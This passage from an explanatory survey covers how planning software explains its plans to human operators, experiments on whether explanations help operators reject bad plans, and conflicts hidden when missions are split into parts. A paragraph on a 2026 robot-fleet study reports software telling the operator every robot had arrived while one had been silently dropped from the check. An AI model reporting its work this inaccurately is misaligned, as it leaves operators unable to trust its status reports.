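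Sometimes it is better to leave both models alone and change the plan to match the operator's expectations. In the 2018 study, the robot's lowest-cost plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that already made sense on the person's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16, and a compromise had a cost of 8.5 with one correction. This approach can save an operator's time when a detour adds little to the plan's cost, but it doesn't work when the operator expects an impossible route, such as one across a closed bridge.

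Recent work gives people more power to correct the planner. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, drop the assumption that either the person or the robot starts with a correct model. In their framework, the person can interrupt the robot to discuss a disagreement, or the robot can start the conversation when the person does something it did not expect, and both models can change as a result.

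*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version for a wheelchair with a robot arm. When the user asks why the arm cannot do something, a language model searches the robot's records for the cause, such as an object it does not recognise or has not located, or a missing precondition. If the system answers that a drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the software overwrites its record.

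If the user insists that an object is present, a vision model searches for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the software adds the object anyway and asks the user to guide the arm towards it. The user's claim therefore overrides the camera result, which is reasonable when the user is sitting in front of the drawer but would be risky with a remote operator relying on an old map.

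Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to locate an object and about 79% of missing preconditions. Of its suggestions for recovery, 78% were correct. Some errors came from obscure names in the robot's records, which listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name. Adding a glossary raised the figure for missing preconditions to 92%. The system deals with single actions, not whole plans, and users can't teach it new skills or kinds of object. The team has not yet run a user study.

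An operator may also need to correct a general rule, such as the one against sending both kinds of engine. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests language models on this kind of repair. They receive action sequences that should work and others that should not, and must change the planning model to fit both. If a fire chief had seen small and big engines go out together many times, a foil that sends both could serve as an example of a sequence that should work. RADAR-X instead uses the foil to find out what the chief is wrong about.

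### When the operator's model is unknown

The planner's model is written down, but the software can only estimate the operator's, and a bad estimate leads to irrelevant explanations. Researchers have tried several solutions. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) replaces the explicit operator model with a learned one that predicts which behaviour people will find puzzling. Dung and Son (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, have the robot work out the person's model through a dialogue that follows set rules. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) lets the two sides exchange arguments and counterarguments until the person understands the decision, even if they still disagree with it.

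*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) assigns probabilities to what the person believes. For example, if there is a 90% chance that the truck's operator already knows about the flood, an explanation that mentions only the bridge has a 90% chance of being enough. This method accounts for uncertainty about the operator's model but not about the planner's.

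Even a perfect estimate of the operator's beliefs could be out of date after one explanation, because people don't always change their beliefs as little as possible. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three online experiments with about 60 people each. In a typical problem, people started with a general rule (worried people find it hard to concentrate) and a fact (a particular person was worried). They then learned that this person could concentrate. In the first experiment, 83% of the classifiable explanations changed the rule and not the fact. In the third, which split the rules into specific cases, people averaged between two and three changes in problems where one would have been enough.

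These were everyday puzzles that didn't involve checking a plan. But an operator who hears that one bridge is closed might reasonably start to doubt the other bridges on the same river. If the software recorded only that one closure, its next explanation would be based on an outdated model of what the operator believes.

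## Operator experiments: do explanations help people reject bad plans?

An explanation can make people more willing to accept a plan whether or not the plan is good. The RADAR-X study included no bad plans, so it could not show whether the students would have caught one. To test that, researchers have to include bad plans and count how often people reject them.

### Why acceptance and trust are poor measures

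Suppose an operator reviews 100 plans, of which 20 are bad, first without explanations and then with them. In this invented example, the number before each arrow is the result without explanations:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 good plans | 64 → 76 | 16 → 4 |
| 20 bad plans | 8 → 18 | 12 → 2 |

With explanations, the operator accepts 18 of the 20 bad plans, up from eight. The operator also accepts more plans overall, 94 instead of 72, and would probably report more trust in the planner. Correct decisions rise slightly, from 76 to 78, but accepting every plan would have produced 80.

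A useful study therefore reports both the share of good plans that people accept and the share of bad plans that they reject. If both rise, people have become better at telling good plans from bad ones. If people accept more of the good plans but reject fewer of the bad ones, they may have become easier to persuade.

Overreliance means accepting a machine's wrong output despite being able to find the error. Accepting some of the 18 bad plans might not count as overreliance, because nothing the operator could see would have revealed the problem. An experiment on overreliance has to give people the information they need to spot the mistake.

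### The IMPACT experiments

The best evidence comes from IMPACT, a US military research project on helping one operator manage several unmanned vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had participants play the operator in a simulation. For each mission, the software offered a recommended plan (Plan A) and a second choice (Plan B). Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of information. At every level, Plan A was wrong in three of the eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

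Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviews this experiment and four related studies for Australia's defence science agency. Before each mission, participants received four messages, two of which were relevant to the task. The three levels of information were:

1. The plan alone, such as a sector search by a particular boat.
2. The plan and the reasoning behind it. A text box and a diagram showed how speed, sensor coverage, vehicle capabilities and the environment had affected the recommendation.
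3. The plan, the reasoning and the uncertainty. The display added notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", and made the uncertain parts of the diagram transparent.

These levels draw on the widely used Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. It divides the information a display can show into the software's proposal, the reasons for it, and the predicted outcome, including how uncertain that prediction is.

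Bhaskara gives the rates for the second and third levels and the improvement over the first, so the figures for the plan alone follow by subtraction:

| Information shown | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | About 76% | About 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Rejecting Plan A meant choosing Plan B, so a coin toss would have scored 50% in both columns. People who saw only the plan rejected wrong recommendations barely more often than that. Adding the reasoning improved both rates. Adding the uncertainty notes raised the rejection of wrong plans by another 14 percentage points and made almost no difference when Plan A was right. Since Plan A was wrong in three missions out of eight, these rates imply that the share of accepted recommendations that were wrong fell from about 26%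 with the plan alone to 19% with the reasoning and 11% with the uncertainty notes as well.

Seeing the software's reasoning could help operators spot a bad plan. Suppose the software recommends a boat because it is the fastest vehicle, but the commander has sent a message asking for a quiet approach. An operator who sees only the boat's name has to work out whether the software took noise into account. If the display lists speed and coverage as the deciding factors, the operator can much more easily notice that noise was left out.

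Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time as the display showed more information. They also found no increase in workload, either in participants' own ratings or in objective measurements.

But the information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so the experiment tested whether people could notice something the software had left out. It did not test what happens when the explanation itself contains a mistake, such as a wrong travel time or a bridge listed as closed after it has reopened.

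Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used similar displays in a task where participants defended a base with a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. The first display showed a map with the vehicles' locations and proposed routes, the second added reasoning and the third added uncertainty. With more information, participants again performed better, and their trust more closely matched the software's reliability. Workload did not rise significantly, but people took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. Fewer bad decisions seem worth the delay when an operator has minutes to spare, though the delay could matter in a fast-moving attack.

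### When extra information made things worse

Bhaskara also describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which adding the age of a report removed the benefit of showing the software's reasoning. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages from headquarters. Software sometimes recommended a change of route. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third group saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour.

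People who saw the reason accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations than people who saw only the recommendation. The third group accepted more bad recommendations than those who saw the reason, and did not differ significantly from those who saw only the recommendation. All three groups rejected a similar share of good recommendations.

Fog can clear in an hour, so knowing a report's age should help, but participants could not tell from the age alone whether the fog had cleared. Wright and colleagues thought the extra detail created ambiguity, and participants seem to have responded by going along with the software.

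The display that showed the reason alone best protected people from bad recommendations, but they liked it least, so a designer who relied on their opinions would have chosen the wrong one. The group that used it rated it significantly less usable than the other two groups rated theirs. Trust was also lowest in that group and highest in the group that saw the report's age as well as the reason, although the differences in trust were small.

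Another of the reviewed experiments had participants choose routes for a simulated team of soldiers and a robot. Those who saw the software's reasoning used less fuel than those who saw only basic information. When the display also predicted how each route would affect the team's resources, fuel use went back up somewhat. Bhaskara concludes that showing the software's reasoning generally improves performance, but that adding further information does not reliably improve it. The rejection rates in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues are the main exception.

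### Does the plan match the operator's priorities?

A plan can also be bad because the planner weighs time, risk and other factors differently from the operator. Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether people could detect such a mismatch in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020). Participants reviewed routes for a robot delivering a package inside a building. The robot had to balance travel time, expected collisions and how much it disturbed people in private areas.

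Each participant received a price list to use as their own priorities, such as $1 for every second of travel, and decided whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. It was in half the test cases, while in the other half the researchers had produced the route using different, randomly chosen priorities.

Every participant saw the route and its estimated time, collisions and intrusiveness. The explanation group also saw one to three alternatives. The software produced these by taking each concern in turn and looking for a good route that did noticeably better on it, usually while doing worse on another. For example, suppose the price list also charges $50 per expected collision. If the robot's route takes 300 seconds with 0.5 expected collisions, it costs $325. An alternative that takes 240 seconds with one expected collision costs $290. If the two are equally intrusive,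 the participant can conclude that the robot gives more weight to avoiding collisions than the price list does.

The researchers recruited 106 online workers and kept the data of 99, each of whom judged three routes. The odds of a correct judgement were about 3.8 times higher with explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this does not mean that people were 3.8 times as likely to be right, although the paper describes it that way. Converting the paper's statistical model into probabilities for a typical participant and question gives:

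| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a route that matches the priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Rejects a route that does not | 44% | 75% |

The model assumes that explanations improve the odds by the same factor in both rows, so these are estimates and not separate counts. Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether the effect differed between good and bad routes and found no significant difference.

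Explanations also raised people's confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4, a medium effect (d = 0.43). Confidence was about the same for good and bad routes, even though people judged the bad ones correctly less often. An operator's confidence was therefore a poor indicator that something was wrong.

This is strong evidence that showing alternatives can help, but the task suited the method unusually well. Participants had exact prices and could use a calculator, so an alternative with a lower total was enough to show that the proposed plan was not the best. Real operators rarely know how many extra seconds it is worth taking to avoid a collision. The study also tested only plans based on mistaken priorities, and participants had no reason to suspect that the estimated travel times were wrong.

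### Finding errors in the planning model

*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could find and correct factual errors in the information used to make a plan. In its simulated rescue missions, four robots (a dump truck, two fire engines and an ambulance) shared seven tasks, such as clearing debris, rescuing people and defusing a bomb. The planner decided which robot did each task, in what order and by which route. Four of the six missions each contained five errors in the information about the robots' capabilities, their speeds or the tasks' requirements.

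Participants first judged whether the plan looked right. If they suspected an error, they could propose a foil, an alternative plan that gave a task to a different robot. The software worked out a new schedule and new routes, then compared the two plans. In one example, moving a debris task from the ambulance to the dump truck made it take 154% longer. The explanation listed the speeds the software had used, 4 metres per second for the truck and 40 for the ambulance. The ambulance's correct speed was 8, so the participant could see which number to fix.

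Eleven people used these explanations, and another eleven used an existing method that showed the differences between plans in a table. On average, the first group corrected 62.7% of the errors and made 1.33 unnecessary changes, while the second corrected 29.5% and made 5.24. Both groups corrected wrong speeds about equally well. The new explanations helped more with wrong capabilities and task requirements, which only they displayed.

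Fixing more errors did not make people better at judging whether they had finished. At the end of a mission, participants decided whether everything was now correct. They were right 18.2% of the time with the new explanations and 22.7% with the tables. At least one error remained in 75% of missions with the new explanations and in all missions with the tables. Many participants had therefore repaired part of the planning model and then approved it with errors remaining.

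Before seeing any explanations, participants judged the original plans correctly about 70–77% of the time. Their lower accuracy afterwards does not show that explanations harmed their judgement, because deciding whether a plan contains any errors is easier than deciding whether none are left, and the study had no group without explanations. Because it had only 22 participants, the study is better evidence that a specific explanation beats a vague one than of how often operators would catch errors in practice.

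The difference between correcting errors and approving a plan matters to a mission planner because a comparison can reveal the assumptions that affect one foil and still leave an error elsewhere hidden. An operator who has just found three mistakes might reasonably feel that the review has worked. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that neither type of explanation was designed to test the whole plan.

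### Comparing explanations with none at all

Many studies compare one explanation with another, so they cannot show whether either is better than no explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) included a group that received no explanations and found no clear benefit from providing them.

A BDI agent is software that chooses its actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions. Winikoff's method explains an action by listing the goals, facts and preferences that led to it. In one example, a robot uses its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six items, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is absent and that the robot prefers the kitchen to a shop. If someone asks why the robot used its own card instead of a colleague's, only two of the six items matter, namely that the robot has a card and that it prefers to use its own.

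The experiment covered three situations with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff divided participants into groups that received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and analysed the answers of 104 people. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. For the robot, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, it was 3.67 and 3.17. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation.

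In two of the six situations, people who read a full explanation were significantly less likely to believe the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. Winikoff suspects long or complicated explanations can reduce confidence. The system was trustworthy, so the extra doubt was a mistake. It might have been useful if the system had been wrong, but the experiment did not measure whether people rejected bad decisions.

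A contrastive explanation can also make the wrong comparison. In one situation, the software compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air. The explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because this applied equally to both methods. Participants preferred the full explanation, perhaps because they had never expected the robot to toss the pancake. Winikoff recommends letting people name the alternative themselves.

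Studies often use only good plans. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) asked 100 online participants to rate explanations of a robot's route across a grid. Participants rated their own understanding higher when an explanation included a reason, such as that a move led to the shortest route. But every route in the study was optimal, so someone who trusted all of them would never have made a mistake.

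### Why people accept bad plans

Operators who manage several vehicles have little time to check each plan. Bhaskara lists overreliance as one possible result of this workload, along with losing track of the situation and losing skills through lack of practice. Overreliance can also be a reasonable response to a planner that is usually right.

If one plan in 20 is bad and a ten-minute check catches half of the bad ones, the operator would spend 400 minutes on checks for each bad plan caught. An explanation that cuts the check to five minutes and makes every bad plan obvious would reduce this to 100 minutes. An explanation that only makes the planner seem competent gives the operator a reason to skip the check.

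At the error rate in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the original ten-minute check would take only about 53 minutes per error found. Participants in that experiment had much more reason to stay alert than someone who works with a reliable planner, so the 81% rejection rate might be lower when bad plans are rare.

Of the remedies researchers have tried, showing uncertainty produced the clearest improvement in rejecting wrong plans, but it has not worked everywhere. In an earlier experiment by Stowers's team, the display with uncertainty notes had the highest rate of correct acceptance but the lowest usability ratings, according to Bhaskara, although the team did not report whether the differences were significant. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) also warn in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* that showing uncertainty may reduce usability and trust. Losing trust is good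 when the plan is wrong, so designers should not remove uncertainty notes just because users dislike them.

The wording of the notes may also matter. An operator who reads "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" knows which part of the plan to question, but one who reads "Time of report: 1 hour" has to work out what the delay means. This could explain why the first kind of note helped and the second did not, though the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

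Showing alternatives worked well in the delivery-robot study. The IMPACT experiment by Mercado and colleagues cannot confirm the effect, because participants saw two plans at every level of information. Alternatives also share any mistakes in the planning model, so if the model wrongly lists a road as closed, none of them will use that road.

A third remedy is to ask for the operator's own plan before showing the machine's. This would give the operator a foil to compare with the recommendation, and could keep the recommendation from shaping their first ideas. None of these experiments compared operators who planned first with operators who did not, and in the RADAR-X study every student planned first. Planning first also takes time and might make people too attached to their own ideas. A test would have to count the good plans operators rejected as well as the bad ones.

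### How far the results apply to trained operators

Most participants in these experiments were not operators. Schneider and colleagues recruited at a university. Winikoff recruited online, as did Sukkerd and colleagues. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 college students monitored a simulated ground robot that accompanies soldiers. They sat in a quiet room with a camera so the researchers could see if anyone began to fall asleep.

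The students answered questions about what the robot was doing and why. Showing its reasoning and predictions made no significant difference to their answers, and trust rose only in the group that saw the reasoning without the predictions. The report concludes that such displays could improve soldiers' trust and awareness of the situation, although its results don't support the claim about awareness even for students.

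Trained operators might do better than students because they know things the planning model leaves out. MAPGEN's operators, for example, noticed flaws in its automatic plans that the software did not measure. Explanations might help experts less, since they would already have caught many of the errors. They might instead help experts more, by revealing assumptions that an expert would immediately recognise as wrong, such as an ambulance travelling at 40 metres per second.

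Operators may also be tired, short of time and responsible for other tasks, which could make them worse at reviewing plans. Bhaskara notes that researchers had not yet tested whether time pressure or extra workload would weaken the benefits of showing more information. These experiments are therefore a safer guide for choosing between displays than for predicting how many bad plans a real operator will reject.

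Long experience with a planner could also change how closely people check it. Perseverance's operators, for example, have seen few serious failures, so they have good reason to expect the next plan to work. A participant who sees three wrong recommendations in eight missions learns to expect mistakes.

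## How splitting a mission into parts can hide conflicts between them

In the operator experiments, people judged one plan at a time. Planners for larger missions often split the work into smaller tasks or give each vehicle its own sub-plan, and an operator may review the parts separately. Each part can then look right even though the mission as a whole fails, because two parts need the same resource or one undoes another's work.

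### Three blocks and two subgoals

The classic example is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman described in his doctoral research in the early 1970s. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on top of A. A robot can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

Some early planners would split this into two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C", and finish one before starting the other. Neither order works well:

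| Move | "A on B" first | "B on C" first | Subgoals interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to table | B onto C | C to table |
| 2 | A onto B | B to table | B onto C |
| 3 | A to table | C to table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | A onto B | |
| 5 | A onto B | A to table | |
| 6 | | B onto C | |
| 7 | | A onto B | |

In the first order, the robot puts A onto B in two moves, then has to take A off again because B can't move with A on top. In the second, it puts B onto C in one move, but A is now at the bottom of the pile, so the robot has to take B off C again to free A.

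Each sub-plan is the shortest way to reach its own subgoal. The best overall plan takes three moves. The first and last work toward "A on B", and the middle one works toward "B on C". A planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the other cannot find this plan.

### NOAH's critics

*The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) proposed that planners avoid committing to an order too early. Sacerdoti's planner, NOAH, left steps unordered until there was a reason to put one before another. It expanded every task by one level of detail, then ran small programs called critics over the whole level before adding more detail. The critics used a table of every fact that more than one step at that level would make true or false.

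For the three blocks, NOAH first expands the two subgoals into two branches:

- clear A, clear B, put A on B;
- clear B, clear C, put B on C.

Putting A on B would cover B, and B has to be clear before the robot can move it. A critic detects this conflict and schedules "put A on B" after "put B on C". Another critic removes a duplicate step, since both branches clear B. NOAH then expands "clear A", which means moving C to the table. Putting B on C would prevent that, so the first critic schedules C's move before it. NOAH arrives at the three-move plan without having to undo anything.

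The critics worked because they compared steps in different branches. But a plan with unordered steps is harder to check than a fixed sequence. *Towards a Theory of Conflict Detection and Resolution in Nonlinear Plans* explains that the planner has to decide whether every order the plan allows would work. Ten unordered actions have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

Later planners avoid listing them all by protecting causal links. When one action makes a fact true that another action needs, they look for any action that could come between the two and undo that fact, then move it before the first or after the second. Other hierarchical planners, including SHOP, build the plan in the order of execution and update the state after each action. If an earlier branch has undone a condition that a later action needs, the later action fails its precondition check.

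Both methods can catch conflicts between branches, provided that the check covers all the branches together.

### Two survey drones and one relay

Suppose two survey drones, North and South, send video to their base through a relay drone that can serve only one of them at a time. Each needs the relay for 30 minutes without a break. North can start from minute 20 and must finish by minute 90. South can start from minute 35 and must finish by minute 75. Each drone has a separate sub-plan that uses the relay at the earliest possible time, and each sub-plan passes its own check.

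| | North uses relay | South uses relay | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| As booked | 20–50 | 35–65 | Both need the relay from 35 to 50 |
| South waits | 20–50 | 50–80 | South misses its 75-minute limit |
| North waits | 65–95 | 35–65 | North misses its 90-minute limit |

Neither order works, because each would produce a negative cycle in the temporal networks that MAPGEN used. If North goes first, the total is 75 − 20 − 30 − 30 = −5, and if South goes first, it is 90 − 35 − 30 − 30 = −5. A rough capacity check would miss this conflict, because the drones need only 60 minutes of relay time, and there are 70 between North's earliest start and its limit.

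The mission is only five minutes short, so an operator who knew about the conflict could fix it in several ways. They could cut either session to 25 minutes or extend either drone's limit by five minutes. If North could pause its transmission, they could also interleave the two tasks, as in the blocks example, rather than finish one before starting the other. North would use the relay from 20 to 35 and again from 65 to 80, with South in between.

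Whether the operator learns about the conflict depends on what the software checks. If it checks the relay across both branches, it finds the overlap, tries both orders and reports that no plan meets every constraint. It can then display the minimal conflict, which consists of the relay's capacity, the two session lengths, the two earliest start times and the two limits.

If the software checks the relay only within each branch, it finds one booking in each and reports two valid sub-plans. The planning model has the information to detect the conflict, so one more check on the combined plan would catch it. An operator could also catch it by comparing the two bookings. Otherwise the problem appears at minute 35, when South tries to use a busy relay. If South waits until minute 50, it gets only 25 of its 30 minutes.

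The conflict is hardest to catch when the planning model leaves out the relay and assumes that both drones transmit directly to the base. No rule in the model then forbids the two overlapping transmissions in the combined plan, so VAL would accept it. Contrastive questions would not help either, because the planner would answer them with the same model. Only a person who knows that both signals pass through one relay can notice the problem. The best override is to add the relay to the model.

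### Explanations that are true of every branch

Suppose the operator asks about each booking in turn. South uses the relay from minute 35 to minute 65 because it cannot start earlier, needs 30 minutes and must finish by minute 75. It could start up to ten minutes later. North uses the relay from minute 20 to minute 50 for similar reasons and could start up to 40 minutes later. These answers are all true, and they make the schedule look as if it has plenty of slack.

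The explanations are also faithful, because they report what determined each sub-plan. They omit the conflict because the software never checked for it, so it didn't affect either booking. More detail about the same decisions would not reveal it. A decomposition tree would not reveal it either, because the path up from South's transmission runs through South's survey to the whole mission without passing through North's branch. An explanation organised by resource would be more useful here, since a single timeline of the relay's bookings would show the overlap.

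*Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a simulation of 20 robots. The routing software reported that all robots had arrived while one of the requested robots was still at its starting position. The software had dropped that robot from its arrival check during replanning, so the report was correct for the remaining robots but not for the operator's original request.

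### When an abstract plan can always be completed

Planners split problems to reduce the number of action sequences they have to search. If a plan needs 16 actions and the planner has three options at each step, there are 3<sup>16</sup>, or about 43 million, possible sequences. If the problem splits into four independent parts of four actions each, the planner has to consider only 4 × 3<sup>4</sup> = 324 four-action sequences.

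The saving shrinks when parts interact, because the planner has to solve them together. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang calculate that the search for one part grows as *b<sup>k</sup>*, where *b* is the number of options for each action and *k* is the number of actions. If *r* parts interact, the search for them together grows as *b<sup>rk</sup>*. In the example, the planner has to search 6,723 sequences if two parts interact, and splitting saves nothing if all four do.

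A hierarchical planner first makes an abstract plan that leaves out some details, then refines it by filling them in. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if every abstract plan can be refined into a working detailed plan, provided that the detailed problem has a solution. With this property, the planner never has to go back and choose a different abstract plan.

One way to guarantee this is to leave out only details that the planner can always add later without disturbing the rest of the plan. For example, if any drone can switch on its camera at any time without affecting the others, an abstract plan can safely leave out the camera. Bacchus and Yang provide a test that can confirm this property from how the planning model is written.

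Leaving out the relay's capacity is unsafe. Suppose South could also record its video and bring it home, which would make the mission possible. A planner that ignored the relay's capacity might still choose the abstract plan "both drones send live video". No refinement of that plan works, so the planner would have to go back and choose another.

Bacchus and Yang call the property a strong requirement that practical problems do not often meet. Real missions share batteries, radio time, equipment and deadlines, and an abstract plan is simple partly because it ignores them. Even if each refinement independently has a 90% chance of working, a planner that never backtracks will get through five levels only 59% of the time. In the experiments that prompted their analysis, hierarchies sped up planning only when most abstract plans could be refined, and otherwise sometimes slowed it down.

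An operator who approves an abstract plan should treat it as provisional until the planner produces the detailed version. Otherwise, people may rely on a commitment that no detailed plan can meet.

### How often language models miss dependencies

When a language model splits up a task, it has to identify both the steps and the links between them. *GNNVerifier* (2026) measured the two separately for GPT-4o on requests that require several software tools. The step and link scores in this table combine the share of the model's items that were right with the share of the right items it found, and a perfect score is 100. The last three columns give the share of plans that matched the reference plan exactly.

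| Type of task | Steps | Links | Original plan | After self-revision | With trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining AI models | 79.6 | 55.3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 43.8% |
| Multimedia | 85.9 | 64.4 | 49.6% | 48.4% | 58.6% |
| Everyday services | 97.1 | 84.2 | 72.8% | 48.2% | 78.8% |
| Larger mixed set | 73.1 | 46.4 | 36.8% | 30.8% | 42.8% |

Links are bound to score lower than steps, because a link can be right only if the steps at both ends are right. But that cannot explain the whole difference, because for everyday services GPT-4o got nearly all the steps right and still made many mistakes with the links.

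Asking GPT-4o to revise its own plan made the results worse in all four sets. The researchers did better with a separate verifier, which they trained on correct plans and deliberately damaged copies. It flagged suspicious steps and links for GPT-4o to fix. Even so, more than half of the plans in two of the sets did not match the reference.

*SwiftBot* (2026) reports higher scores for GPT-4o on simpler video and speech processing jobs. The model's decomposition accuracy was 94.3%, and it identified 91.5% of the subtasks that could run in parallel. Missing a chance to run subtasks in parallel only wastes time. The 91.5% figure does not count the more dangerous mistake of running subtasks in parallel when they need the same resource.

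GPT-4o is an old model, but newer models also fail many tasks that require coordination. In the *MultiUAV-Plat* (2026) drone benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 87–98% of basic tasks, depending on the software around it, but only 48–54% of tasks that required several drones to coordinate. Those tasks may also be harder for other reasons, so missed dependencies may not explain the whole difference.

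Splitting a task among several language-model agents creates more opportunities for mismatched assumptions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues that analysed seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. About 42% of the failures came from poor specification or system design, and about 37% from misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or information that one agent did not pass on.

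Agents that share resources can also block each other when none of them makes an obvious mistake. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) seated five agents around a table with five forks, where each needed two forks to eat. If every agent picks up the fork on its left, they all wait forever for a second one. Without communication, the group got stuck in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A rule about which fork to pick up first brought Gemini's rate down to 0%. Three rounds of messages before each move did the same, but a single round barely helped.

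Agents can also fail to give a resource back. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested computer-use agents on conflicts within a team and found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 failed more than 58% of closing actions. They often did not release a shared lock or hand over a task. In the drone mission, the equivalent would be North finishing its transmission but leaving the relay reserved.

### What checking recovers

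*Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) reports an experiment that closely resembles the relay problem. Three language-model agents each planned routes for three robots on a shared grid. When the agents had no information about each other's robots, only 2 of 20 runs ended with every robot delivered and no collisions. On the first of two maps, every run delivered all nine robots but had one to five collisions, all between robots belonging to different agents.

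The software checked each proposal against the whole plan, but it counted a collision as a penalty, so it could accept one if the proposal improved the plan enough in other ways. In 13 of the 20 runs, every agent eventually had the best routes for its own robots. The plan then stopped improving with the collisions still in it, because the agents had no information about them.

When the software showed agents which robots had collided and the other robots' routes, all 40 runs were safe. A single agent that controlled all nine robots was safe in 39 of 40 runs, so most of the danger came from splitting the task without sharing information. Even in the successful team runs, about 30% of the proposals that were fine for an agent's own robots would have caused a collision with another agent's robot. When the researchers merged all the agents' changes without checking the combination first, the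 plan got worse in 32 of 185 rounds on one map and 37 of 148 on the other.

Other systems use fixed rules for particular conflicts. In 3 of 13 language-model runs that Tuzov and colleagues analysed, the saved plan sent an extra robot to a pickup that another robot was already handling. Both assignments were valid in the plan's format, and all three runs still finished. After two other runs had stalled with four of five tasks complete, the team added a rule that removes the extra pickup and repeated those runs. Both repeats finished, but the team used them to replace the failed runs, so it is unclear from the results how much the rule helped.

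A validator that checks tasks one at a time can easily miss a dependency between them. The validator in *OSDAG* (2026) accepts a task if the robot can reach the object and perform the action, and if every dependency listed for the task refers to a real task. A task with no listed dependencies passes the last test automatically, so the validator can catch a reference to a nonexistent task but not a dependency that the language model left out.

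Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, check the joint plan instead. Their software turns safety rules into formulas and explores the states that the combined plan can reach. For the relay, the rule would be

G ¬(North uses relay ∧ South uses relay)

where G means "at all times". If the plan breaks a rule, the language model receives the sequence of events that led to the violation and tries to repair the plan, up to a fixed number of times. The method assumes that a safe plan exists. In the relay example there is none, and a series of failed repairs would not prove that, whereas the two negative cycles do.

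*IMR-LLM* (2026) leaves less of the scheduling to the language model. The model proposes operations for industrial robots, and the software represents them as a disjunctive graph. This graph can record that two operations must not overlap without deciding which goes first. When the researchers had the language model do the scheduling instead, it could not produce feasible and efficient plans for complex tasks.

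Lim and colleagues require an expert to confirm that each formula captures the intended safety rule, but the expert will have no formula about the relay to check if nobody has mentioned it.

### People miss interactions too

The best evidence on human review is indirect and comes from software development. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) studied code changes that work separately but fail when combined. In one example, one agent adds a cache that stores prices, and another adds a bulk update that changes prices only in the database. After an update changes a price from 100 to 80, the combined program still returns 100.

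On tasks built to produce such conflicts, combining the changes caused new failures in 97% of runs. An accurate message about the other change prevented the failures in 82%. The researchers also had agents redo pairs of real changes that human developers had already reviewed and merged, and found a conflict in only 1 of 834 runs. Review and earlier development may have made those changes compatible, but the study did not observe the reviewers, so it cannot show how many conflicts they caught.

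Robot operators can create conflicts themselves when they solve one robot's problem and miss the effect on another. In a litter-collection test in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a remote operator took control of a robot to pick up a piece of paper it had failed to detect. The operator put the paper in the box, but then made the robot collide with another while returning it to its starting posture.

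*LLM-Driven Self-Refinement for Embodied Drone Task Planning* (2025) compared automatic plan correction with advice from people. Experts in AI and drones could spot spatial problems directly. People with no technical training often suggested corrections the drones could not carry out, and they did worse than the automatic system on everything except path planning.

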